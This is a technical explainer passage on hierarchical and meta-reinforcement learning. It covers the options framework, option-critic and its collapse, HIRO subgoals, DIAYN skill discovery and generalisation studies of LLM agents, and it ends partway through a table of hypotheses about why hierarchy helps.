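# Hierarchical and Meta-Reinforcement Learning: Routes to More General Agents and What They Mean for Predictability

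## Reinforcement learning and the aim of a more general agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and, since 2022, large language models.

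An agent trained this way is usually good at what it practised and much worse at anything else. Two long-running lines of research try to make agents more general. Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds an agent out of reusable pieces of behaviour, while meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent across many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly. Both also affect how well an observer can predict what the agent will do, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust it with real work.

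### A robot on a grid

A cleaning robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four grid of squares, and its charger is in the top-right corner. The *state* is a full description of the situation, which here is the square the robot occupies. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *reward* is 1 for the move that reaches the charger and 0 for every other move. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting corner to the charger. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. A table with one arrow per square would be enough for this floor, but for much larger problems researchers use a neural network.

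The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards usually discounted. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how steeply:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If γ is 0.9 and the shortest route to the charger takes six moves, the reward arrives five steps after the first move and the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A two-move detour lowers the return to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Discounting therefore favours the quicker route, even though the reward at the charger is the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) interprets γ in several ways, as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a device that keeps an infinite sum finite.

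The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, a square beside the charger has value 1, a square two moves away 0.9, a square three moves away 0.81, and the starting corner 0.59. These values are enough to determine the best policy, which is to step onto the charger if it is adjacent and otherwise move to the neighbouring square with the highest value. The robot starts without these values, so many algorithms estimate them from experience. Others adjust the policy directly, without estimating values, by raising the probability of actions that appeared in high-return episodes.

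### When the agent cannot see everything

The robot on the grid always knows which square it is on, but most agents can't be sure where they are from what they observe. A camera may show a corridor that looks like many others. Researchers call this *partial observability*. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. On leaving the office, the agent may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. A policy based only on the current observation must treat the two halls alike, and if it always makes the same move in a hall, it takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer. Choosing moves at random helps a little, and the best policy without memory goes east with probability of about 0.6 and west with probability of about 0.4. Memory helps far more, because what the agent did and saw earlier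 can reveal which hall it is in.

Under partial observability, a good policy depends on the history of observations and actions as well as on the latest observation. In principle, the agent can compress that history into a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule after every step. Finding the best policy over belief states is intractable for all but small problems, so in practice a neural network with some form of memory learns its own summary of the history. This makes the agent harder for an observer to predict, because the same input can now produce different actions depending on what came before it.

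### Language models as agents

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers to instructions before applying reinforcement learning. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model itself. The reward typically comes only at the end, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

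To turn the model into an agent, developers put it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file; ordinary software carries out the command and appends the result to the text; the model reads the result and writes again. The *context window*, the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once, serves as the agent's working memory. Whatever the agent has learned about the present task has to be in this window or in notes it can fetch, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed while it works. This design makes the agent's policy history-dependent, which it needs to be because a website or a large codebase has plenty of state that the agent cannot observe directly.

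### Two difficulties: finding reward and explaining it

An agent can learn from reward only after it has found some. Finding it is the hard part when reward is sparse, meaning that almost every action earns nothing. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) contains a minimal example in which a chain of states has a reward only at the far right end, and the agent must go right at every step to collect it. With 21 states, the agent needs twenty correct moves in a row. An agent that chooses each move by flipping a fair coin succeeds about once in a million episodes, and each extra state doubles the expected number of episodes needed.

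The most common exploration method works much like that coin. The agent mostly takes the action it currently rates highest and occasionally takes a random one. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) argued that the time such methods need to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states. They held that efficient learning requires "deep exploration", which means accepting losses over a sequence of actions because it may lead to something informative.

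Language-model agents meet the same problem in a different form. A popular training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt one task several times and scores each attempt *i* against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) explains. Pretraining eases the problem because a pretrained model does not search at random, but it also makes success depend on what the model could already do. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) states that the starting model must already be able to search intelligently, since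 it is unlikely to find the goal by chance. At the start of 2026, it was doubtful that models could do this. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave leading models three interactive tasks with a limited number of moves and found that they explored too little, often ending well behind simple hand-written rules.

The other difficulty is working out, once a reward arrives, which of the many earlier actions deserve the credit. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the question to Marvin Minsky in 1961, and Kaelbling and colleagues called it the biggest problem facing a reinforcement-learning agent.

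The grid shows why distance hurts. Let the robot start with a value estimate of zero for every square. After each move it nudges the estimate for the square *s* it has just left towards the reward *r* plus the discounted estimate for the square *s′* it has entered:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here α sets the size of the nudge. The first time the robot reaches the charger, only the last square on its route gains any value. On the next trip along that route, the square before it gains some too. Value moves back one square per episode, so the starting corner stays at zero until the sixth success. Faster variants update many squares at once, but they need a rule for sharing the credit among them.

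GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out that this becomes crude over long tasks, where one wrong command in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sound ones after it. In one setup for repairing real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt and were scored only once, at the end. Zhang counted 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main purpose is to assign credit better. A better formula cannot solve all of the problem, though. Zhang constructs a case in which part of the state is hidden and the complete record of text, actions and outcomes is equally consistent with an action having helped or hurt.

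### What "more general" means

If the charger moves to the top-left corner, the trained robot still heads for the top-right, because its table of arrows encodes one floor plan and no method of looking for a charger. A neural network can do better than a table, but only if training rewards it for doing so, and for a long time training did not. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much of the field tested agents on exactly the environment they had trained in.

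Their remedy starts with a *task distribution*: a collection of tasks, each with a probability. Write *c* for whatever identifies a task, such as the position of the charger, and *p(c)* for its probability. The performance of a policy π is then its expected return across the collection:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\,[\,G(\pi, c)\,]$$

The agent trains on some of the tasks and is tested on others. In Procgen, a suite of video games with procedurally generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. One agent is more general than another, in this sense, if it earns a higher expected return over the distribution, including unseen tasks. Researchers often also report the gap between training and test return, but the gap alone can mislead, because an agent that acts at random has no gap and does equally badly on training and test tasks.

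The definition makes generality relative to *p(c)*. New levels of a familiar game are a much easier test than a new game, so a claim that an agent "generalises" means little without knowing which it faced. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method could improve generalisation in every setting, because a method that helps in some may do harm in others.

Experiments with language-model agents show how much the choice of training environment matters. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in all five. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where a model had trained, but by an average of only a little over 3 points in the other four. Some transfers made sense, such as the larger model's 18-point gain in WebShop, a simulated online shop, after it practiced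 answering questions with a search engine. Training sometimes lowered scores in other environments. After training in BabyAI, a grid world, the same model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers found that the model had come to rely on the list.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B. Training in one environment mostly lowered success in the others. For instance, after training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The starting model had already been trained briefly on WebShop, so it had a recently learned skill to lose there. That doesn't fully explain the losses, because WebShop training also cut success on simulated household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%. A simple change to the training tasks recovered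 some of the loss. When the researchers added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the Sokoban attempts, WebShop success after training was 24.8%.

Both studies used models of at most eight billion parameters, so neither settles how well the largest current systems transfer. They do support the modest conclusion that reinforcement learning on one task can teach habits that fit only that task. Training on a wider range of tasks helps, although nobody can train on every task in advance. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, a crafting game, it matched a TextCraft specialist and kept its WebShop score almost intact.

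### Two proposals

One proposal is to reuse parts of behaviour. Opening a door is much the same job whatever lies behind it, so an agent with a sub-policy for doors need not relearn the motion in each new building. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) connects this idea to both of the difficulties above and to transfer. If the agent in the chain of 21 states has two sub-policies, "five steps right" and "five steps left", it needs four correct choices instead of twenty, and choosing by coin flip reaches the reward on average once in sixteen episodes. Credit for the reward also has to be shared among only four decisions. But the right sub-policies have to come from somewhere. A poor set can slow learning down or rule out the best behaviour, and discovering a good set can take more experience than solving the original task directly. Klissarov and colleagues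 therefore expect discovering sub-policies to be worthwhile mainly when the agent will face many tasks that share parts.

The other proposal is to learn to adapt. Meta-RL trains the agent over a distribution of tasks so that it can work out which task it is in from its first few observations and rewards, rather than relying on one fixed behaviour for every task. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a reason for this. An agent in an unfamiliar task is uncertain how that task works, and this uncertainty acts like hidden state even when the agent can see everything around it. In their guessing game, an agent labels a picture of a piece of clothing and keeps guessing until it is right. Standard training produced an agent that, when wrong about a new picture, repeated the same wrong label for ever. Its first guess was always right on the training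 pictures, so it had never needed a second. An agent that ruled out each failed label did just as well in training and much better on new pictures. Ruling out labels is a very simple form of learning that happens within the episode, after training has ended.

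## What a sub-policy is

A designer who builds an agent out of reusable routines, such as one for opening doors, has to decide when each routine may start, how it chooses actions while it runs, and when it stops. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an *option* by these three choices, and most research on hierarchical reinforcement learning still uses their definition.

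### The options framework

An option is a triple:

$$o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The *internal policy* π chooses actions while the option runs. The *termination condition* β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives there. For an option that opens doors, the initiation set would be the states where a door is present, the internal policy would have the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition would be 1 once the door is open. An option can stop on failure as well as success. Sutton and colleagues also describe an option for docking with a battery charger, which stops when the robot has docked or loses sight of the charger.

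In state *s*, a high-level policy μ picks an option whose initiation set contains *s*. The option's internal policy then picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the option stops there with the probability given by β. The internal policy keeps picking actions until the option stops, and then μ chooses again. This makes the state alone a poor guide to what the agent will do next. For example, halfway through a movement, an option for picking up an object and one for putting it down may call for different actions in the same state.

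Researchers often simplify the triple. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), for example, lets every option start in any state, which leaves only the internal policy and the termination condition to specify. Other papers stop every option after a fixed number of steps.

### The value of an option

Suppose the agent starts option *o* in state *s* at time *t*, and the option runs for *k* steps. The return splits at the point where the option ends:

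$$G_t = \left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} \right] + \gamma^k G_{t+k}$$

The bracket holds the rewards that the agent earns while the option runs. Everything after that depends on later choices and lies at least *k* steps away, so it carries a factor of γ to the power *k*. Taking expected values gives the value of choosing *o* in *s* and following μ afterwards:

$$Q^\mu(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V^\mu(s_{t+k}) \right]$$

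Here V^μ(s) is the average of Q^μ(s, o) over the options that μ might choose in *s*. The duration *k* stays inside the expectation because it is usually random. On a slippery floor, the same option may last five steps one time and nine the next. For the best high-level policy over a given set of options *O*, a maximum replaces the average:

$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V^*_O(s_{t+k}) \right]$$

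To check the equation, suppose the cleaning robot on its four-by-four grid has two options, each covering three moves of the six-move route to the charger. The second option earns the reward of 1 on its third move, so its value at the midpoint is 0.9², or 0.81. The first option earns no reward and takes three moves to reach the midpoint, so its value at the starting corner is 0.9³ × 0.81, or about 0.59. The corner has the same value when the robot chooses every move separately. If the equation discounted by γ only once per option, the corner would be worth about 0.73, even if the first option took fifty moves to reach the midpoint.

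A decision problem in which each choice takes a variable amount of time is a *semi-Markov decision process*. Sutton and colleagues showed that any fully observed task, together with a fixed set of options that always run to their end, forms such a process. This result lets researchers carry over existing learning methods with small changes. The agent can update its estimates each time an option ends:

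$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \right]$$

In this rule, *r* is the discounted reward collected during the option and *s′* is the state in which it ended. Each update moves value back by a whole option, rather than by one square as in the single-step rule. Sutton and colleagues showed this with a planning method that repeatedly sweeps through every state of a four-room grid. With options leading to the doorways and a goal in one of them, every state had an accurate value after two sweeps, while most states still had a value of zero when only single moves were available.

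### Counting decisions

Suppose every room in a building has a doorway on each of its four sides, and a robot has to make a 20-step trip that ends at the third doorway on its route. If the robot chooses among four *primitive actions*, the single moves up, down, left and right, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. If it instead chooses among four options, one for each doorway of the room it is in, the trip takes three choices and there are only 4³, or 64, possible sequences. Many control problems involve far more than 20 steps. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone that acts every 0.03 seconds makes 1,000 decisions in a 30-second flight.

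These counts somewhat overstate the advantage of options. A learning agent doesn't try every sequence, because it uses its value estimates to decide which ones to ignore. Each doorway option solves a small navigation problem, which isn't counted. Agents also commonly keep their primitive actions, so this robot would choose from eight possibilities at each decision.

*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) quantifies this trade-off for tasks with predictable moves and a single rewarded goal. It measures the difficulty of learning from experience as the number of available choices multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. The trip scores 4 × 20 = 80 without options and 8 × 3 = 24 with them. But if the doorways were mostly off the route and the options shortened the trip only to 12 decisions, the score would be 8 × 12 = 96, worse than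 with no options.

The formula is a rough estimate, but it has some experimental support. Li and colleagues combined it with a measure of how hard the goal is to find and compared the result with how much experience four learning algorithms needed on two grid worlds and two puzzles. Most correlations were around 0.7 or higher, although they chose the weighting of the two measures that gave the best fit.

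### Macro-actions, managers and phases

A *macro-action* is a sequence of actions that is fixed regardless of the agent's state. In Sutton and colleagues' four-room grid, each move works as intended with probability 2/3 and otherwise sends the agent in one of the other three directions. A macro-action of five moves would go as planned only about 13% of the time. A doorway option works much better because its internal policy chooses each move based on where the agent has landed. Formally, a macro-action is still an option, but its internal policy depends only on the number of steps taken. This rigidity can be a drawback even when every move works. Li and colleagues proved that there are environments in which adding macro-actions always increases their measure of learning difficulty, however many are added and whichever ones the designer picks.

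A *goal-conditioned hierarchy* replaces the menu of options with subgoals. The high-level policy, or "manager", sets a subgoal *g*, and a single low-level policy π(a | s, g), the "worker", tries to reach it. The idea dates back to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's 1993 work on feudal reinforcement learning. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explains that the manager sees the environment in less detail than the worker, and that the worker is rewarded for reaching the subgoal. Each subgoal defines a different sub-policy, so one network can supply an unlimited number of them. These sub-policies become options once the designer adds a rule for stopping, such as reaching the subgoal or running out of time. However, the manager can set subgoals that the worker cannot reach.

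Some goal-conditioned agents have no stopping rule. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) note in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that methods which learn from a fixed dataset typically choose a new subgoal at every step. Such an agent still differs from an ordinary policy because its worker receives a nearby subgoal as input instead of the distant final goal, and learning to reach something nearby is easier.

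An ordinarily trained single network may also walk to a door, open it and go through. An observer could describe this as three options in a row, but the network need not contain anything that corresponds to them. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm, not the architecture, makes an agent hierarchical, so they allow for a single network with options encoded implicitly in its weights. Their criterion works well for classifying research, but an observer may know little about how a finished agent was trained. A more useful test for such an agent is whether an internal variable selects the sub-policy, so that changing the variable changes what the agent does over the following steps.

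### Options that last one step, or for ever

An option can be as short as a single action. If β is 1 everywhere and the internal policy always chooses "up", the option lasts one step and is the same as the primitive action "up". Sutton and colleagues included this case deliberately, so that a high-level policy could mix single moves with longer behaviours. An agent whose options all last one step therefore satisfies the definition without being hierarchical in any interesting sense.

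At the other extreme, β can be 0 everywhere. The high-level policy then chooses once and does not choose again unless the episode ends. The value equation still works because γ to the power *k* shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, leaving the discounted reward that the option's internal policy collects. The update rule above fails, however, because it applies only when the option ends. Sutton and colleagues developed "intra-option" methods that learn from every step, provided that the option's behaviour depends only on the current state.

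Designers often add a time limit to keep an option from running forever. An option that stops after exactly 20 steps needs a clock, because the current state doesn't include how long the option has been running. Klissarov and colleagues mention stopping with a constant probability of 1/20 at each step instead, which needs no clock. The average duration is still 20 steps, but individual runs vary widely, and more than a fifth of them end within five steps.

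A stranger case is an option whose internal policy solves the whole task. It meets the definition, and the high-level policy only has to select it. By Li and colleagues' measure, the task becomes almost trivial, although all of the original difficulty remains inside the option. The definition is therefore not enough to determine which options are worth having.

### The claimed benefits

Researchers usually claim that good options help with exploration, credit assignment, transfer and planning. Klissarov and colleagues regard planning as working together with the other three rather than as an independent benefit. They also suggest that options can make an agent easier to interpret.

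In the chain of 21 states, five-step options helped with both exploration and credit assignment, because the agent had to get only four choices right and divide the credit among those four. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments in the four-room grid, agents with doorway options reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. Li and colleagues' theory suggests that options help most with exploration. Each extra option slows learning by giving the agent more combinations of state and choice to evaluate, but it improves exploration as long as it makes random choices more likely to reach the goal. Li and colleagues proved that in some environments a set of options can make exploration easier but learning from the resulting experience harder.

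Whether an option transfers depends on how the designer specifies it. Wibault and colleagues contrast "navigate to corner A", which is useful in one place, with "navigate to the corner directly ahead", which an agent can reuse wherever there is a corner. To plan with options, the agent needs a model that predicts where each one will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. Planning the trip through three doorways then takes three predictions instead of the twenty needed for single moves, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

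These arguments are plausible, but practical results give some reason for caution. Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that options and similar skills had played no part in most of reinforcement learning's major successes, including superhuman play on Atari games and the training of language models on human preferences. The theory is also still less developed than the experimental work, according to *Realizable Abstractions* (2025).

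### The price of hierarchy

An agent that fully observes its state never needs options to act optimally, because some policy over primitive actions always does at least as well as any hierarchy. Options are appealing because they can help the agent learn faster. In the lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Luo writes that an agent without a hierarchy can also find an optimal policy, but "it may take forever!"

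An agent that can use only its options may be unable to learn the best behaviour. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a four-room grid with four options, each leading to a different doorway. An agent restricted to these options can act optimally only if the goal is in a doorway. If the goal is in the middle of a room, no amount of training will help, because no choice of options reliably takes the agent there.

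Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot with a pre-trained skill for opening doors. The skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push-and-jiggle motion, where a more flexible low-level policy would have succeeded. If the skill terminates only when the door opens, the robot will keep pushing indefinitely. A time limit returns control to the high-level policy, but if that policy has no other way to get through the door, it can only start the same skill again. A robot that has kept its primitive actions could find the right motion, but it would have to search one movement at a time, which the skill was meant to avoid.

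Keeping the primitive actions makes the best behaviour possible again, but it can slow learning. Jong and colleagues gave an agent all four primitive moves plus the four doorway options, which it could start from anywhere. It learned more slowly than an agent with no options. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, so each time the agent selected an option at random, it lost whatever progress it had made towards the goal. Sutton and colleagues had placed their goals in a doorway or about two steps from one, which probably partly explains their better results. When Jong and colleagues removed the states in the goal's room from the initiation sets, the agent learned faster than the one without options. This required knowing in advance which room held the goal, but it shows that the initiation set, which many researchers leave out, can determine whether options speed up or slow down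 learning.

Committing to an option until it ends can slow an agent down. In another of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses an open space using options that each lead to a landmark. The agent took 600 steps when it ran every option to its end, but 474 when it could switch whenever another option had a higher value, because it could turn towards the next landmark before reaching the current one. The best possible route took 425 steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that switching in this way never lowers the expected return, provided that the agent's option values are correct.

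Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, found that switching recovers only part of the loss. In a small grid world they built, where every step gives a reward of −1, they compared high-level policies optimised for running each option to its end with policies optimised for choosing again at every step.

| High-level policy optimised for | Return when options run to their end | Return when the agent chooses at every step |
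|---|---|---|
| Running options to their end | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first policy switch freely saved one step, and optimising for free switching from the start saved three more. Liu and Jing recommend that the agent commit to options while it gathers experience, because long, consistent behaviour helps it explore, and choose at every step once it is deployed. Their guarantee that choosing at every step does no harm covers only two-level hierarchies. In deeper ones, the lower levels may have different rewards from the levels above, and choosing again from the top at every step can then make the agent perform worse.

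## How sub-policies are learned and what they add

The doorway options in the four-room grid were useful because their designer knew the floor plan. For most problems, nobody knows the useful routines in advance, so the agent has to learn them. This requires a training signal for the sub-policies, and researchers have mainly tried three: the return on the task, the distance to a subgoal, and how easily the sub-policies can be told apart by the states the agent visits.

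### Learning options from return

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained options using only the task's return. The designer chooses only the number of options. Every option can start in any state, and the agent adjusts the parameters of each option's internal policy and termination condition in the direction that raises the expected return.

For the internal policies this works much as it does in an agent without options: actions that lead to a high return become more likely. The termination condition takes more explaining. Suppose option *o* is running when the agent arrives in state *s′*. With probability 1 − β the option continues, which is worth Q(s′, o). With probability β it stops and the high-level policy chooses afresh, which is worth V(s′) on average. The value of arriving is therefore

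$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s') = Q(s',o) - \beta_o(s')\,A(s',o)$$

where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the *advantage* of carrying on over choosing again. Raising β slightly changes the value of arriving by −A times the increase. Adding up this effect over every arrival gives the termination gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o)$$

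Here J is the expected return on the task, ϑ are the parameters of the termination conditions, and d(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in *s′* while running *o*, with later arrivals discounted. The update makes stopping less likely when carrying on is worth more than choosing again, and more likely when it is worth less. If carrying on is worth 0.81 and a fresh choice 0.73, the advantage is 0.08 and β falls. If carrying on is worth only 0.59, the advantage is −0.14 and β rises.

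The early results were encouraging. In the four-room grid, the options tended to stop near doorways, although they weren't explicitly trained to. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, option-critic recovered faster than two agents without options. With eight options, it also beat DQN, an early deep-learning agent that chooses single actions, on three of four Atari games.

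### Why options collapse

Bacon and colleagues also noticed that their options became shorter during training. They expected this, because an agent that fully observes its state can act optimally without options, so keeping them long doesn't raise the best return it can achieve. The shortening comes from the termination gradient. If the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest value, V(s′) equals that value, and the advantage of the running option is zero at best. The gradient can then raise the stopping probability β wherever another option looks slightly better, but it can never lower it. Value estimates fluctuate during training, so β keeps rising. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports that β quickly reached 100% on Atari games, so every option lasted a single step.

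In another form of collapse, the agent relies on a single option. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, explain that the high-level policy avoids options that perform badly, and an option that never runs gets no training signal and so can't improve. An option that does better early on can therefore dominate permanently. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, saw something similar when they gave agents two options on standard simulated-robot tasks. The agents used one option to gain momentum at the start of the episode, then used only the other.

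Harb and colleagues tried to prevent the shrinking with a *deliberation cost*, a fixed penalty η each time an option stops. They reasoned that choosing an option takes much more computation than following one. A one-step option incurs the full penalty at every step, whereas an option that continues with probability 0.9 incurs only about 0.11η per step if γ is 0.99. The penalty changes A to A + η in the termination gradient, so β now falls unless the running option is worse than a new choice by more than η.

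The penalty η lengthened options. In Amidar, a maze game, they ended mostly at intersections, where the agent has a decision to make. Scores improved too, but unevenly. A penalty of 0.02 raised the score on Hero from 2,625 to 20,100, but on Breakout only from 395 to 430. With a penalty of 0.03, Hero dropped to 13,490 and Breakout to 363, which is lower than Breakout's score with no penalty. The effect depends on how large η is relative to the values in the game, so the designer has to tune it for each game.

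Longer options are not necessarily better. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) compared several kinds of penalty in the four-room grid. With plain option-critic, options lasted 1.5 steps on average and the agent took about 27 steps to reach the goal. A penalty that depended on how long the option had lasted produced options of 27 steps, and the agent took 69 steps to reach the goal. Their method sets the penalty to the running option's value minus that of the best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. Its options lasted three steps, and the agent reached the goal in 19 steps. They had to train the penalty on this difference directly, because an agent that learns the penalty from return sets it to zero.

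### Rewarding progress towards a subgoal

Goal-conditioned training gives the lower level a reward of its own. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, called their version HIRO. Every few steps, the high-level policy sets a subgoal *g*, which is a desired change in the position of the robot's body and limbs. The lower level then earns

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

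at each step, which is minus the distance between where it is and where it should be. Suppose a robot on a line stands at position 2 and receives the subgoal +5, so its target is 7. If it moves to 3, its reward is −4; if it moves to 1, its reward is −6. After each step HIRO adjusts the subgoal to keep the target in place, so at position 3 the subgoal becomes +4. The high-level policy learns from the task's own reward, summed over the steps between its decisions.

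This design avoids both forms of collapse. The high-level policy decides at fixed intervals, so its choices cannot shrink to single steps, and the lower level is rewarded for different behaviour under different subgoals. The lower level also gets a useful signal from the first step, long before the robot has found any reward in the task itself. However, the designer has to choose a distance measure that suits the problem.

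When both levels train at once, the high-level policy's old experience becomes outdated as the lower level improves. Early in training, the subgoal +5 might have moved the robot by only 1 because the lower level had not yet learned to walk. Later, the same subgoal moves it by 5. HIRO therefore relabels old experience with whichever of ten candidate subgoals is most likely to make the current lower level repeat the recorded actions. The candidates include the original subgoal and the change that actually occurred.

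Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. After up to ten million steps, HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block out of the way, and 66% at pushing a block into a chasm to serve as a bridge. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on any of these tasks. The researchers also could not get reasonable results from option-critic, possibly because its options had to learn to walk from the task reward alone.

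### Learning skills without a task

An agent can also learn sub-policies without a task. In DIAYN, a method by Eysenbach and colleagues, the agent draws a label *z* at random at the start of each episode and uses it to choose actions until the episode ends. Each label defines a *skill*, as sub-policies are usually called in this line of work. Training makes the skills visit different states, so that an observer who sees only the state can guess the label.

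*Mutual information* measures how much the state reveals about the label:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally likely skills, the mutual information is one bit if one skill stays in the left half of a room and the other in the right half. It is zero if both wander everywhere. Since the agent cannot compute the second term exactly, it trains a second network, the discriminator *q*, to guess the label from the state, and rewards the skill with

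$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where *p(z)* is the probability of drawing the label. With four skills, a state from which the discriminator is 90% sure of the right label earns about 1.28, and a state that reveals nothing earns 0. DIAYN adds a bonus for acting randomly within each skill, which pushes the skills further apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another's territory would soon stray into it.

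The agent draws all labels equally often throughout training, so every skill keeps getting practice. An earlier method learned how often to draw each label, and it soon drew only a handful. On simulated robots, DIAYN produced running, hopping and backflips with no reward for any of them. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a high-level policy to choose a skill every 100 steps, and a simulated ant learned to visit five waypoints in order, a task on which agents without a hierarchy did poorly.

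Skills can be easy to tell apart and still be useless. On a simple grid, the ideal solution divides the squares evenly among the skills, so four skills on the cleaning robot's floor would each patrol four squares, and any that helped it reach the charger would do so only by luck. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) points out that mutual information can also give the same score to a set of skills that explores widely and one that does not. Two skills that each stay within a step of the start are as distinguishable as two that cross the building in opposite directions, provided they never visit the same state. DIAYN did better on the waypoint task when the discriminator was given only the ant's centre of mass, but a person had to know that position mattered. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning By Discovering Intrinsic Options*, Zhang, Yu and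 Xu (2021) instead learned such skills alongside the task and reported higher success rates than those of agents without a hierarchy on robot tasks with sparse rewards.

### Where the gains came from

By 2019, hierarchical agents were solving tasks on which other agents made no progress, but it was unclear which part of the hierarchy explained their success. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the possible causes. They used four tasks with the simulated ant: walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor, pushing a large block aside to reach a target, pushing a small block to a target, and doing the same in a maze. They tested four hypotheses. In these, "semantic" describes choices that mean something in the task, such as where to walk, rather than how hard to turn a joint.

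| Hypothesis | Claimed benefit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| H1: temporally extended training | Each high-level decision covers many steps, so information about reward spreads faster | Helps, but an agent without a hierarchy can get the same benefit |
| H2: temporally extended exploration | Keeping to one behaviour for several steps carries the agent further | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| H3: semantic training | Values are easier to learn for places to go than for joint torques | Negligible |
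| H4: semantic exploration | Trying random places is more informative than trying random torques | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |

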